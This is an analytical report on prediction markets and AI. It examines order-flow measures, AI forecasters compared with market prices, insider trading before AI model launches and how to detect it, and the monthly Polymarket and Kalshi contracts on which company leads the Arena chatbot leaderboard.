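Qin and Yang compared VPIN with forecast accuracy in 1,019 markets. A VPIN 0.1 higher was associated with a Brier score 0.02 worse, while a bid-ask spread one cent wider was associated with a Brier score 0.04 better. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect, because informed traders should improve prices and high trading costs should keep them away. Qin and Yang interpret high VPIN as order flow that degrades the forecast. They suggest that wide spreads occur in specialized markets, where casual traders stay away and experts set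 the price.

The correlation has several other possible explanations. VPIN may just detect thin trading. In a quiet market, one person's order can fill a whole bucket, which scores 1 whether or not that person knows anything. The median VPIN was 0.97 for cryptocurrency and above 0.99 for politics, so almost every bucket was one-sided. Qin and Yang could not calculate VPIN for five of the eight subject categories, including science and technology, which combines AI with weather, space and medicine.

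Uncertain questions could also produce the pattern. A perfectly calibrated price of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 cents but 0.09 at 10 or 90 cents. Markets on uncertain questions therefore score worse even when their prices are as good as possible. Private information is also worth most in these markets, so informed traders should prefer them. Qin and Yang controlled for each market's average price, but only with a linear term, which cannot represent an expected score that peaks at 50 cents.

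Timing also matters because the Brier score in this study averages errors over a market's whole life. Suppose an insider starts buying in the final week and moves the price from 40 to 90 cents, and the event happens. VPIN rises and the forecast improves, but the market's score stays poor because it includes the larger errors from earlier weeks.

Even if VPIN does measure the balance between informed and casual traders, a shift in that balance could make prices more or less accurate. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's example, casual traders distort prices but also make research profitable. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, a study of crowd size and market accuracy, describes the same tension.

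The result for spreads also counts against the idea that informed trading harms accuracy. Market makers widen their spreads when they fear informed traders. If those traders made forecasts worse, wide spreads should go with worse scores, but Qin and Yang found that they went with better ones. Question difficulty seems the most likely explanation for the VPIN result. Polymarket introduced fees for different subjects in different months of early 2026, which offers a better test. Qin and Yang estimate that the fees raised both spreads and VPIN, but they did not measure the effect on Brier scores.

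### Does order flow improve on the price?

Qin and Yang also tested whether traders who look informed are right more often. They examined the first large trades in each market, counting a trade as large if it was at least $100 and in the top tenth by size for that market. These trades backed the correct outcome 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for all trades. Runs of three or more larger trades in the same direction did no better than average. The two-point advantage may not reflect knowledge, because the comparison ignores the prices traders paid. Someone who buys only 90-cent favorites will be right about 90 percent of the time but only break even.

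*OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) describes in full a more demanding test, on 15-minute bitcoin contracts. These contracts pay out according to whether the price is above or below a set level at the end of the window, and Young had hoped to make money from them. The model used 43 features from Polymarket's order book and from bitcoin trading on Binance, including recent price changes, volatility and the balance of purchases and sales. Like Meese and Rogoff, Young kept refitting the model as new data came in and scored it only on later contracts.

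Across 355,814 forecasts from 54 days in early 2026, the model had a Brier score of 0.165, slightly worse than the 0.163 for the midpoint of Polymarket's bid and ask prices. Its average calibration error was also higher, at 2.6 percentage points compared with 1.4 for the midpoint. Simulated trades lost about 12 percent of the stake after costs.

When Young scored the model on data that included the contracts used to fit it, it seemed to rank outcomes slightly better than the market (p = 0.001), but this advantage disappeared on new contracts. Any claim that order flow predicts AI contracts should also have to hold up on contracts that weren't used to fit the model.

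The Binance data could still have been useful for a fraction of a second, because Polymarket's quotes took a median of 347 milliseconds to respond to a large move on Binance. This fits the theory that order flow forecasts prices only while slower traders are catching up. In a quiet AI contract, slower traders might take hours to catch up, but no study in this group has measured the delay.

Young's result is a weak guide to AI contracts for other reasons. The gap between bid and ask in these bitcoin markets was one cent about 92 percent of the time, much narrower than is typical on Polymarket. Traders in bitcoin contracts can also follow a continuous outside price, but no such price exists for a contract on next month's best chatbot. Young warns that the data on trade direction were noisy. The features described trading as a whole, so the test cannot show whether particular accounts' purchases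 predict anything.

### A few accounts and two exchanges

Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied individual accounts on Polymarket. According to The Jerusalem Post, their study covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading in 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. The newspaper reports that about 3 percent of traders are responsible for most price discovery, the process by which new information enters a price. These traders are usually the first to react to news, and they tend to push prices towards the correct outcome.

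The researchers identified skill by comparing the direction of each account's trades with what random trading would produce. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that 3.1 percent of accounts were skilled and another 0.1 percent were market makers, and that together they took over 30 percent of profits. In later data, 44 percent of the skilled accounts were still skilled, compared with the 3 percent or so expected by luck. The group is therefore stable enough to be worth following, although more than half of its members lost the label.

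Profits alone are a worse guide to skill. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites an estimate that the top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of all profits on Polymarket, but choosing accounts by their profits also selects lucky ones. The paper adds that this research does not separate knowing whether an event will happen from knowing when. The main uncertainty in contracts on AI model releases is usually the date, so a trader who predicts elections well may have no advantage there.

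Trading on Kalshi is similarly concentrated. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined its 2024 election contracts, whose traders were 86 percent male and half under 30. Where traders lived was related to which side they backed, but not among people with more than 100 trades. This group did most of the trading and had the most influence on prices. Positions followed party registration more closely on PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016. Traders' political leanings therefore need not distort prices if profit-seeking traders can bet enough to correct them.

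This is hard to reconcile with Le's finding that large political trades on Kalshi were made at worse-calibrated prices. But a trade's size is a poor measure of the trader's skill, since a professional may split an order into small pieces and a confident amateur may place one large bet. Prices can also be too close to 50 percent without favoring either party.

When both exchanges list the same event, the price on one often moves first. Dubach summarizes a comparison by Ng and colleagues (2026), in which Polymarket led around the 2024 presidential election and in politics and entertainment. Kalshi led in sports and when its share of trading was higher. The summary gives no result for AI. Until there is one, the exchange with more trading in a given contract is better to watch.

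### AI forecasters against market prices

AI systems can now read hundreds of news articles in minutes, so researchers can use them to test how much public information a price leaves out. The largest scored comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from public forecasting platforms, and entrants receive the platform's current forecast with each of these questions. Not every platform uses real money, but the same test works on their forecasts.

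*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed results for the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market forecast they had been given, though they could have matched it by copying. None beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The two that came closest to beating it were a system from the startup Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

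An earlier result shows that market prices contain information AI systems miss. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two versions of Cassi's system. One compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if the two differed widely. This improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, even though the system had already searched for up-to-date information.

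In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* questions whether the top systems forecast independently or combine existing forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because a system that starts from the market price can match a superforecaster without adding any information to that price.

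The cleanest test would withhold the price from the AI and use only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test, which compared a system called AIA Forecaster with market prices on 64 contracts in August 2025. Its developers acknowledged that this was too few to show which was more accurate. If two forecasts' Brier scores typically differ by 0.1 on a single question, detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 400 independent questions.

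Tests on past events can be much larger, but a model may find later news reports or have learned the outcome in training. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that avoids both problems. The model makes a forecast as of a chosen date, using only Reddit posts written before then, and the benchmark scores it against both the outcome and Polymarket's price on that date. The date has to be recent enough that the model did not learn the outcome in training.

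AI systems have also done very well in direct competition with people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. Professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. These contests did not compare AI forecasters with market prices.

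Reports of trading profits suggest the opposite of ForecastBench's results, but they are weaker evidence because they come from the traders themselves, and people who lose money rarely announce it. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, had gained 6 percent since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and that a developer at its competitor Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. With fair bets, the chance of a gain as large as the developer's is at most one in 55,000, so if a million people tried, up to 18 would succeed by luck.

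Luck probably does not fully explain the profits, since the developer's AI could spread its bets over many markets. The profits are also compatible with the ForecastBench results, because a benchmark scores a forecaster on every question, while a trader can bet only on the contracts that seem mispriced. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the developer did not expect to repeat these profits, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

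This competition should improve prices in small markets. A forecast that Astral Codex Ten ordered from FutureSearch cost $8 and took five minutes, so research can now pay for itself on contracts too small to justify an analyst's time. In Grossman and Stiglitz's example, when research costs a tenth as much, the share of discoverable information missing from the price falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. Cheap research does not help with facts that nobody outside a company can look up, such as an unannounced launch date.

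## Trading ahead of AI model release dates

An AI company's employees, contractors and business partners may know a launch date before it is public. Contracts on AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, according to The Information. In a typical contract, a Yes share pays $1 if a company releases a new model by a stated day. Someone who knows the date can buy Yes shares cheaply a few days before the launch, and outsiders who notice the purchases may guess that a launch is near.

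### Bets on OpenAI's launches

In early December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Information reported that four of the accounts together made over $13,000 on bets they placed within about a week.

The price the accounts paid affects what we can infer from this profit. At 10 cents a share, they would have needed to stake only about $1,400 to make $13,000, on an outcome that traders considered unlikely. At 80 cents, they would have needed $52,000, and most traders would already have expected the launch.

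The largest reported sum was bet on the web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. According to Ground News, which summarizes press coverage, 13 brand-new wallets bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before the launch. A wallet is a blockchain account, and one person can open many. The average stake was nearly $24,000 per wallet, which is large for such thinly traded contracts.

The financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on events related to OpenAI, including the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes another of its cases, from November 2023, when OpenAI's board had just removed chief executive Sam Altman. Someone used a new wallet to bet on Altman's return, made more than $16,000 and then stopped using the wallet.

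The 77 flagged positions were spread across 60 wallets, so at least 43 wallets had only one each. Most of the wallets therefore had a single success, which is not enough to tell whether the owner could repeat it.

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. An internal investigation found that the employee had used confidential company information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. The dismissal makes it more plausible that insiders owned some of the 60 wallets, but it does not confirm this for any particular wallet.

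The 2026 prosecution of a Google employee over Polymarket bets concerned search data, not AI model capability. It is relevant here only because a company can know its launch dates, like its search data, before anyone else does.

### Whether a model will come out, and when

Hardly anyone doubted in December 2025 that OpenAI would release another model eventually. Inside information was valuable because it revealed the date.

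*Whether Is Not When* separates what traders know about whether an event will happen from what they know about when. It does this by comparing prices across a "ladder", a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. If a contract on a launch by 13 December trades at $0.30 and one on a launch by 31 December trades at $0.80, traders see an 80 percent chance of a launch by the end of the month. They also see a 37.5 percent chance (0.30/0.80) that the launch comes by the 13th, given that it comes by the end of the month.

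The same method splits a trader's profit into two parts. Someone who buys 1,000 of the earlier shares for $300 makes $700 if the launch is on the 11th. Of this, $75 comes from correctly predicting a launch by the end of the month, and $625 from correctly predicting that it would come early.

The researchers applied the method to ladders on geopolitical conflicts. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before the first public report, prices correctly predicted 56 percent of 208 unscheduled events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, whose dates were known in advance. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from timing. But once the researchers knew the current price, no group's trades helped them predict whether an event would happen within days.

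This is evidence against the idea that outsiders can forecast launches by following certain accounts. AI launches could be different, since a product launch involves many people who have little to do with security, but nobody seems to have run this test on them. The practical advice still applies to AI launches. An 80-cent price for a launch by the end of the year doesn't indicate that one is imminent, and near-term warnings in the study were more often right when they were based on the whole ladder of contracts instead of a single one.

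### How a leakage score works

Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposed a way to measure how much of a price's movement came before the news:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at $0.20, trades at $0.60 just before the news and pays $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, because half of the total move came before the news. A score of 0 means the price had not moved by then, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final payout.

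The score can be misleading when a contract opens close to its final value. One contract asked whether a certain politician would appear in newly released files about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. It opened at 94 cents and reached 99.6 cents before the assumed time of the news, so it scored 0.93 even though it rose less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore excludes contracts that open below 10 cents or above 90 cents, contracts that move less than five cents in total, and contracts whose score changes greatly when the assumed time of the news shifts by a few hours.

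Contracts on launch dates need another correction because their prices should fall as the deadline approaches without a launch. For example, if a contract opens at $0.50 with 30 days left and the chance of a launch is the same every day, its price after 20 days without a launch should be 1 − 0.5^(10/30), or about $0.21. If the company then launches the model, the uncorrected score is (0.21 − 0.50)/0.50, or −0.59, even though traders responded only to the passing of time. If the price had stayed at $0.50, the uncorrected score would be 0, but the price would be 29 cents higher than expected without new information, so the corrected score would be +0.59.

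A market can get a high score without insider trading. The price may have risen because a journalist reported a rumor that the analyst overlooked, or because many people made the same good guess. Nechepurenko therefore planned to label a past market as a case of informed trading only if it had a high score, a large share of its volume came before the news, and its biggest winning trades came from unusual wallets. A wallet counts as more unusual if it is less than 48 hours old, has traded in fewer than three other markets, gets its money from few sources, or trades within two hours of the contract's resolution.

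### Results and false alarms

Nechepurenko has not published a score for any OpenAI launch. *ForesightFlow* mentions trading before the releases of OpenAI's browser and Google's Gemini 3.0 as known cases, but neither is among the eight episodes Nechepurenko collected to check the method.

The method failed in its first trial, which covered other subjects. Nechepurenko scored 725 markets on politics, regulation and company news, and 683 comparison markets, mostly on sport, where insider trading should be rarer. Positive scores were more common in the comparison group, probably because the trial assumed that the news broke 24 hours before each contract resolved. Political news often breaks earlier than that, so the method probably treated reactions to public news as leaks or missed the leaks entirely.

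Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, then used AI models to search for the actual time of each event. Few markets survived the checks:

| Step | Markets left |
|---|---|
| Relevant subject and at least $50,000 in volume | 12,708 |
| Software could classify how the contract resolves | 2,375 |
| Event happened, for contracts with a deadline | 1,151 |
| AI found the time of the event with enough confidence | 442 |
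| Complete price history | 358 |
| Score met the conditions on prices | 88 |
| Score stayed similar when the event time shifted | 12 |

When a second AI model repeated the date search on a sample of markets, it found the same date as the first only 58 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were over court cases and regulatory decisions, and launch dates should be easier to find. But a company may release a model first to a few testers, then to paying customers, and a week later to everyone, and a score based on the wrong date would be useless.

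The result most relevant to AI launches comes from a group of 19 recent markets on military events and company news, including product launches and AI rankings. The median score was −0.55 before correcting for approaching deadlines and −0.34 after, meaning that prices typically moved away from the eventual outcome. There is no sign that leaks are the norm, but only about six of the markets concerned companies, so the result doesn't rule out leaks before particular launches.

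The score also cannot give a warning, because an analyst can calculate it only after the event has happened and its time is known. Nechepurenko designed a separate detector that would learn from scored markets to recognize suspicious trading in open ones. Its inputs include order flow over the past five minutes to an hour, how far each trade moves the price, whether trades arrive in bursts, and the age and history of the wallets. Nechepurenko had not yet trained the detector when *ForesightFlow* appeared, and has reported no results for it.

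Even a good detector of informed trading would raise many false alarms. To calculate how many known cases would be needed to test one, Nechepurenko assumed that it catches 70 percent of markets with informed trading and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. At those rates, it would raise about 28 false alarms for every correct one if one market in 100 has informed trading, and still more than two if one in ten does. The detector would therefore be most useful for contracts where leaks are common, which may or may not be true of AI launches.

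### Suspicious accounts

Another approach is to look for suspicious accounts instead of suspicious price moves. Gómez-Cram and colleagues' test of trading skill cannot identify people who bet once and leave, because it needs at least ten events per account. They therefore added a simpler rule, which *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes in detail. The rule flags an account that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, bet at least $1,000, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. It flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758.

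In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the American operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They alleged a profit of $409,881, and one of the flagged accounts had made $409,882, so the rule can probably catch real insiders.

No one knows how many innocent people it also catches. Nechepurenko lists several kinds of trader who behave the same way, including newcomers attracted by a famous event, people collecting promotional bonuses, and regular traders who open a new wallet for each bet for privacy. A heavily covered product launch could attract all of them.

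Gómez-Cram and colleagues also found that order flow from the flagged accounts strongly predicted outcomes (t = 8.65). An account had to make at least $1,000 on the event to be flagged, so its bets were almost certain to agree with the outcome, though Nechepurenko takes the result as a sign that the rule catches many real insiders. The flagged accounts' order flow also predicted the next price change, with a much smaller t-statistic of 2.54, but the profit requirement could have produced some of that result too.

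### How often similar bets lose

A list of suspicious winners leaves out everyone who made the same kind of bet and lost. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, looked for bets of at least $2,500 within an hour on outcomes with odds of 35 percent or less. It identified 556 wallets whose owners opened an account, won such a bet and often cashed out and disappeared. In military markets, 152 of these wallets won 97.2 percent of the time and made $8 million, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). A high win rate was guaranteed, though, because only wallets that had won such a bet were listed.

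If prices are well calibrated and nobody has inside information, at least 65 percent of bets at 35 cents or less should lose. Suppose that 1,000 new wallets place large bets at 20 cents and that 50 of the owners already know the outcome. All 50 win, as do about 190 of the other 950, and about 76 percent of the 1,000 bets lose. An investigator who studies only the winners would find about 240 suspicious accounts, about 21 percent of which belong to insiders.

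The losing bets make it possible to estimate the share of insiders. If a fraction s of bettors know the answer and the rest win as often as the price p implies, the overall win rate is:

win rate = p + s × (1 − p)

In the example, the win rate is 24 percent at a price of 20 cents, so s is 5 percent. Unusual Whales's figures for OpenAI are not enough to calculate s, because a list of suspicious positions leaves out the number of similar bets that failed.

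Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir's screen of Polymarket for signs of informed trading offers a rough guide. The trades they flagged won 69.9 percent of the time, so about 30 percent lost, even though profitability was one of the screening criteria. Long-shot bets by new wallets on AI launches probably lose well over half the time, unless a large share of the bettors are insiders.

Launch dates make this selection problem worse. If a company releases four models a year, a trader who bets every week that the next one will arrive within seven days loses in 48 weeks and wins in four. Reporters look at the accounts that bet just before a launch, so they see only the four wins. At a fair price of about 8 cents, a $1,000 bet in a winning week makes about $12,000, close to what the four GPT-5.2 accounts made together.

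The 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser are also weaker evidence than 13 separate cases would be, because they all bet on the same launch. One person may have owned several of the wallets, and others may have been copying. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, warned that unusual bets on Polymarket are easy to see and that big traders and bots often copy them.

A fair test would fix the rule for selecting bets in advance. For example, a researcher could record every bet of at least $1,000 by a wallet less than a week old on a launch-date contract priced below 50 cents, and compare the win rate with the prices paid. This rule uses only information available when the bet is made, so it could also flag bets before a launch. If the average price is 20 cents and half of the bettors are insiders, about nine independent launches would usually be enough to detect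 them. If only a tenth are insiders, it would take roughly 200 launches, more than the major AI companies are likely to make in a few years.

### What bans remove

OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information reports that more companies are making sure their stock-trading rules also cover prediction markets. Kalshi has also banned insiders. Tech Times reports that an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast was suspended and fined more than $20,000 after Kalshi reported suspicious trades to its regulator.

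These rules protect people who trade against insiders. Leaving fees aside, every dollar an insider makes on Polymarket comes from another trader. Fear of insiders also widens spreads, which makes trading more expensive for everyone, and gives outsiders less reason to research the question.

In markets on launch dates, however, insiders may supply most of the information in the price that isn't already public. Suppose public information gives a launch a 30 percent chance. A price of $0.30 then has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If insiders trade until the price has moved halfway to the contract's eventual payout of $1 or $0, it reaches $0.65 before a launch and $0.15 when there is none, and the expected score improves to about 0.05. A ban that stopped all insider trading would return the score to 0.21.

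Company bans could have a large effect even if companies rarely catch anyone. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made about $3,250 each. If losing a job at OpenAI costs an employee $500,000, a bet with that profit isn't worthwhile once the chance of dismissal exceeds 0.65 percent. Bans are less likely to stop someone who passes the date to a friend, or who has enough money to make hundreds of thousands of dollars from one launch. Some of this trading will probably continue on Polymarket, because wallets there don't have to carry a name.

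Forecasters who rely on suspicious trades are using a signal that companies and exchanges are trying to eliminate. The signal is also easy to fake. Someone could open several new wallets, buy Yes shares, wait for bots to follow and then sell to them at a higher price. This becomes more profitable as more people treat new wallets as a sign of inside information.

### What a launch date says about capability

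A contract on whether OpenAI will release a new model by a given date pays the same for a minor update as for a major advance. Outsiders could at best infer from the bets placed before GPT-5.2's release that a model was coming, not how well it would perform.

An earlier launch also does not necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The gap between releases fell from 97 days to 29, but this does not show that OpenAI's models had started improving three times as fast. A company may launch early because training went well or to respond to a rival. To learn about capability from these contracts, a forecaster would also need a contract on the new model's benchmark score.

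No supply indicator could have identified 11 December as the release date of GPT-5.2, because the figures are published too rarely or too late. Even someone who knew when OpenAI finished training the model would have had to guess how long testing and preparation would take.

Past release dates would have helped forecasters only a little, because one release every 97 days implies about a 7 percent chance of a launch in any given week. An insider's purchase could raise that estimate considerably, but only a few days before the launch. The bets on GPT-5.2 came within about a week of its release and those on the browser within 40 hours, so neither would have helped anyone forecasting three months ahead.

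## Monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model

Every month, Polymarket lists a contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. "Best" means first on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of chatbots by people's votes, formerly called LMArena or Chatbot Arena. DeFi Rate, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists the results and trading volumes for the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026 in *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Few other AI contracts have repeated so often on nearly the same terms, so this one offers the best chance to compare prices with a persistence forecast.

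### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. Only votes made before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance! in its explainer *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026).

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. The chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on the gap between their scores:

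chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

Arena picks the scores that make the actual votes most likely, so a win against a strong opponent raises a score more than a win against a weak one. On 24 November 2026, Google had the top two models, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,539 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528. By the formula, Carbon should win only 51.6 percent of votes between the two.

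Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. Arena's "style control" setting corrects for this by adding length and formatting to the equation as separate terms, so that the score reflects how people would vote if both answers looked alike. The public leaderboard has style control on by default, but the monthly contracts use the ranking with it off. Most visitors therefore see a different ranking from the one that decides the bets. For December 2025, Polymarket also listed a version that used the default setting, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows. (Accrue is a website that republishes Polymarket data.)

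### What the two exchanges pay for

Polymarket's contract resolves to the company that owns the highest-scoring model at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. For most of the contract's history, alphabetical order settled ties, which favored Google over OpenAI and xAI. The December 2026 rules compare companies by rank first, then by score including hidden decimals, and use alphabetical order only if a tie remains.

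Kalshi's contract is about named models, and it uses the leaderboard as it stands at 10 a.m., two hours earlier. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* ranks models by the "Rank (UB)" column, which is one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margin of error. Several models can share first place, so ties are broken by highest score, then most votes, then earliest release.

These differences have led to different payouts. In October 2026, Polymarket paid out on Google, but all three models that Kalshi had listed lost. In July, Polymarket paid out on Anthropic, but someone who had bought every Claude model on Kalshi's list would have lost the entire stake. Adding up Kalshi's prices for one company's models therefore doesn't give that company's chance of winning, because the winner may be a model that Kalshi has not listed.

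Kalshi has also written terms for a third kind of contract, *TOPAI*, which pays if an organization is the sole leader on at least one day before a deadline. If a company led alone for one day in the middle of the month, its TOPAI contract would pay, but its monthly contracts might still not pay.

Over the 15 months, traders traded about $202 million on Polymarket's contracts and $12 million on Kalshi's. Asterisk's figure of about $25 million for AI contracts on both exchanges must have covered a narrower set or a shorter period. But much of the $202 million had little to do with forecasting the winner. In the March 2026 contract, people traded $3.1 million on Baidu, which had almost no chance, and $1.6 million on Anthropic, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*. Seven companies that had been priced at 3 percent or less in January accounted for about two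 thirds of the contract's volume. Many of these traders were probably buying No shares at 99 cents or more for a small, nearly safe return.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, traders gave the company about an 80 percent chance of having the top model at the end of the month. *Moonshots EP 186* (2025), notes on a technology podcast, reports that the market turned in Google's favor during OpenAI's live coding demonstration, with Google's price rising from about 25 percent to about 80 percent.

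Arena's scores explain this better than the demonstration does. Mowshowitz (2025) notes in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that GPT-5 was clearly first on Arena's default ranking. It also ranked first on the ECI, which Epoch AI introduced later that year. With style control off, however, GPT-5 had 1,462 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471. That nine-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.3 percent of votes, but it was enough to put Google ahead. Mowshowitz adds that Google would also have won a tie.

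Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* confirms that Polymarket's contract resolved to Google on 31 August. Someone who bought shares in the OpenAI outcome at 80 cents because they expected GPT-5 to be the most capable model lost their money, even though they were right about GPT-5.

Mowshowitz concludes that GPT-5 fell short of expectations, because traders had expected it to lead even under these rules. That seems right for traders who had read the rules, though some may have learned about style control only when the price collapsed. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, which may have lost it votes. Google's model had not changed since the day before, so the jump in Google's price did not mean that Google had overtaken OpenAI in capability.

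### From Google to Anthropic in early 2026

A copy of Polymarket's page *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, saved on 12 January 2026, shows Google at 79 percent, xAI at 10.3, OpenAI at 5.5, and Anthropic, which went on to win, at 3.6. DeepSeek had 3 percent, Alibaba 1 percent, and five other companies less than 1 percent each.

With several possible winners, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. Anthropic contributes (1 − 0.036)², or 0.93, and Google contributes 0.79², or 0.62. The other nine companies add about 0.01, for a total of 1.57. The alternatives score as follows:

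| Forecast on 12 January for the end of March | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal chance for all 11 companies | 0.91 |
| Polymarket's prices | 1.57 |
| 79 percent for the current leader, the rest split equally | 1.59 |
| 100 percent for the current leader | 2.00 |

The market scored better than a forecast that gave Google a 100 percent chance of staying in front, but much worse than one that gave all eleven companies equal chances. Traders' second choice was xAI. Their views on which company might replace Google improved the market's score by only 0.02 points over a forecast that gave Google the same 79 percent and split the rest equally among the other ten companies.

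A single miss does not prove that the price was wrong, since events with a probability of 3.6 percent should happen about one time in 28. The market was also still tiny, with less than $22,000 traded on Anthropic in the six weeks since the contract opened.

The leader changed after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. That model won Kalshi's February contract, and Anthropic won Polymarket's. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of February* reports that at least one account had bought Anthropic's February shares at an average of 4.4 cents, so some traders still thought the company was unlikely to win.

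*The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (PredictMarketCap, 2026) reports that by 24 March, the market gave Anthropic a 96.9 percent chance of having the best model at the end of the month. That forecast had a Brier score of about 0.001. But traders had learned of Anthropic's lead from the leaderboard, like everyone else. Claude models already held the top two places, and a persistence forecast made that day would have scored a perfect 0.

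Some people could have known more, because Arena lets companies test models before release. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the number of these tests at more than 300 in its profile *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. A company that has tested its next model this way has a good idea of where it will rank. If anyone at Anthropic had such a result by 12 January, the price of 3.6 cents did not reflect it.

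### Prices against persistence

The table shows which company won each monthly Polymarket contract. It also shows the winners one and three months earlier, which are the persistence forecasts for those horizons. Volumes are in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Winner 3 months earlier | Winner 1 month earlier | Winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | – | – | Google | 7.5 | 0.29 |
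| Sep 2025 | – | Google | Google | 2.9 | 0.09 |
| Oct 2025 | – | Google | Google | 4.7 | 0.28 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Google | Google | 7.5 | 0.81 |
| Dec 2025 | Google | Google | Google | 36.3 | 0.47 |
| Jan 2026 | Google | Google | Google | 29.0 | 1.54 |
| Feb 2026 | Google | Google | Anthropic | 22.5 | 3.23 |
| Mar 2026 | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | 16.2 | 0.56 |
| Apr 2026 | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | 21.1 | 1.41 |
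| May 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 22.3 | 0.06 |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 8.2 | 1.69 |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google | 4.2 | 0.10 |

A persistence forecast, which assumes that the current leader will stay in first place, was right for 12 of 14 months (86 percent) when made one month ahead and for 8 of 12 (67 percent) when made three months ahead. The four misses at three months came from only two events, because Anthropic's rise in February caused the misses for February, March and April.

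Fewer contracts have dated prices. PredictMarketCap recorded prices for the June contract on 24 March, and Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model at the end of March* showed prices for the May and June contracts on 26 May. Orrery's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of April* covers the last week of the April contract.

| Contract | Days ahead | Leader at the time | Prices | Winner |
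|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2026 | 98 | Anthropic | Anthropic 57%, OpenAI 28%, Google 27% | Anthropic |
| Mar 2026 | 78 | Google | Google 79%, xAI 10%, Anthropic 4% | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | 35 | Anthropic | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI 2% | Anthropic |
| Aug 2025 | 24 (before GPT-5) | Google | OpenAI 80%, Google 25% | Google |
| Mar 2026 | 7 | Anthropic | Anthropic 97% | Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | 6 | Google | Google 97% | Google led to 29 Nov |
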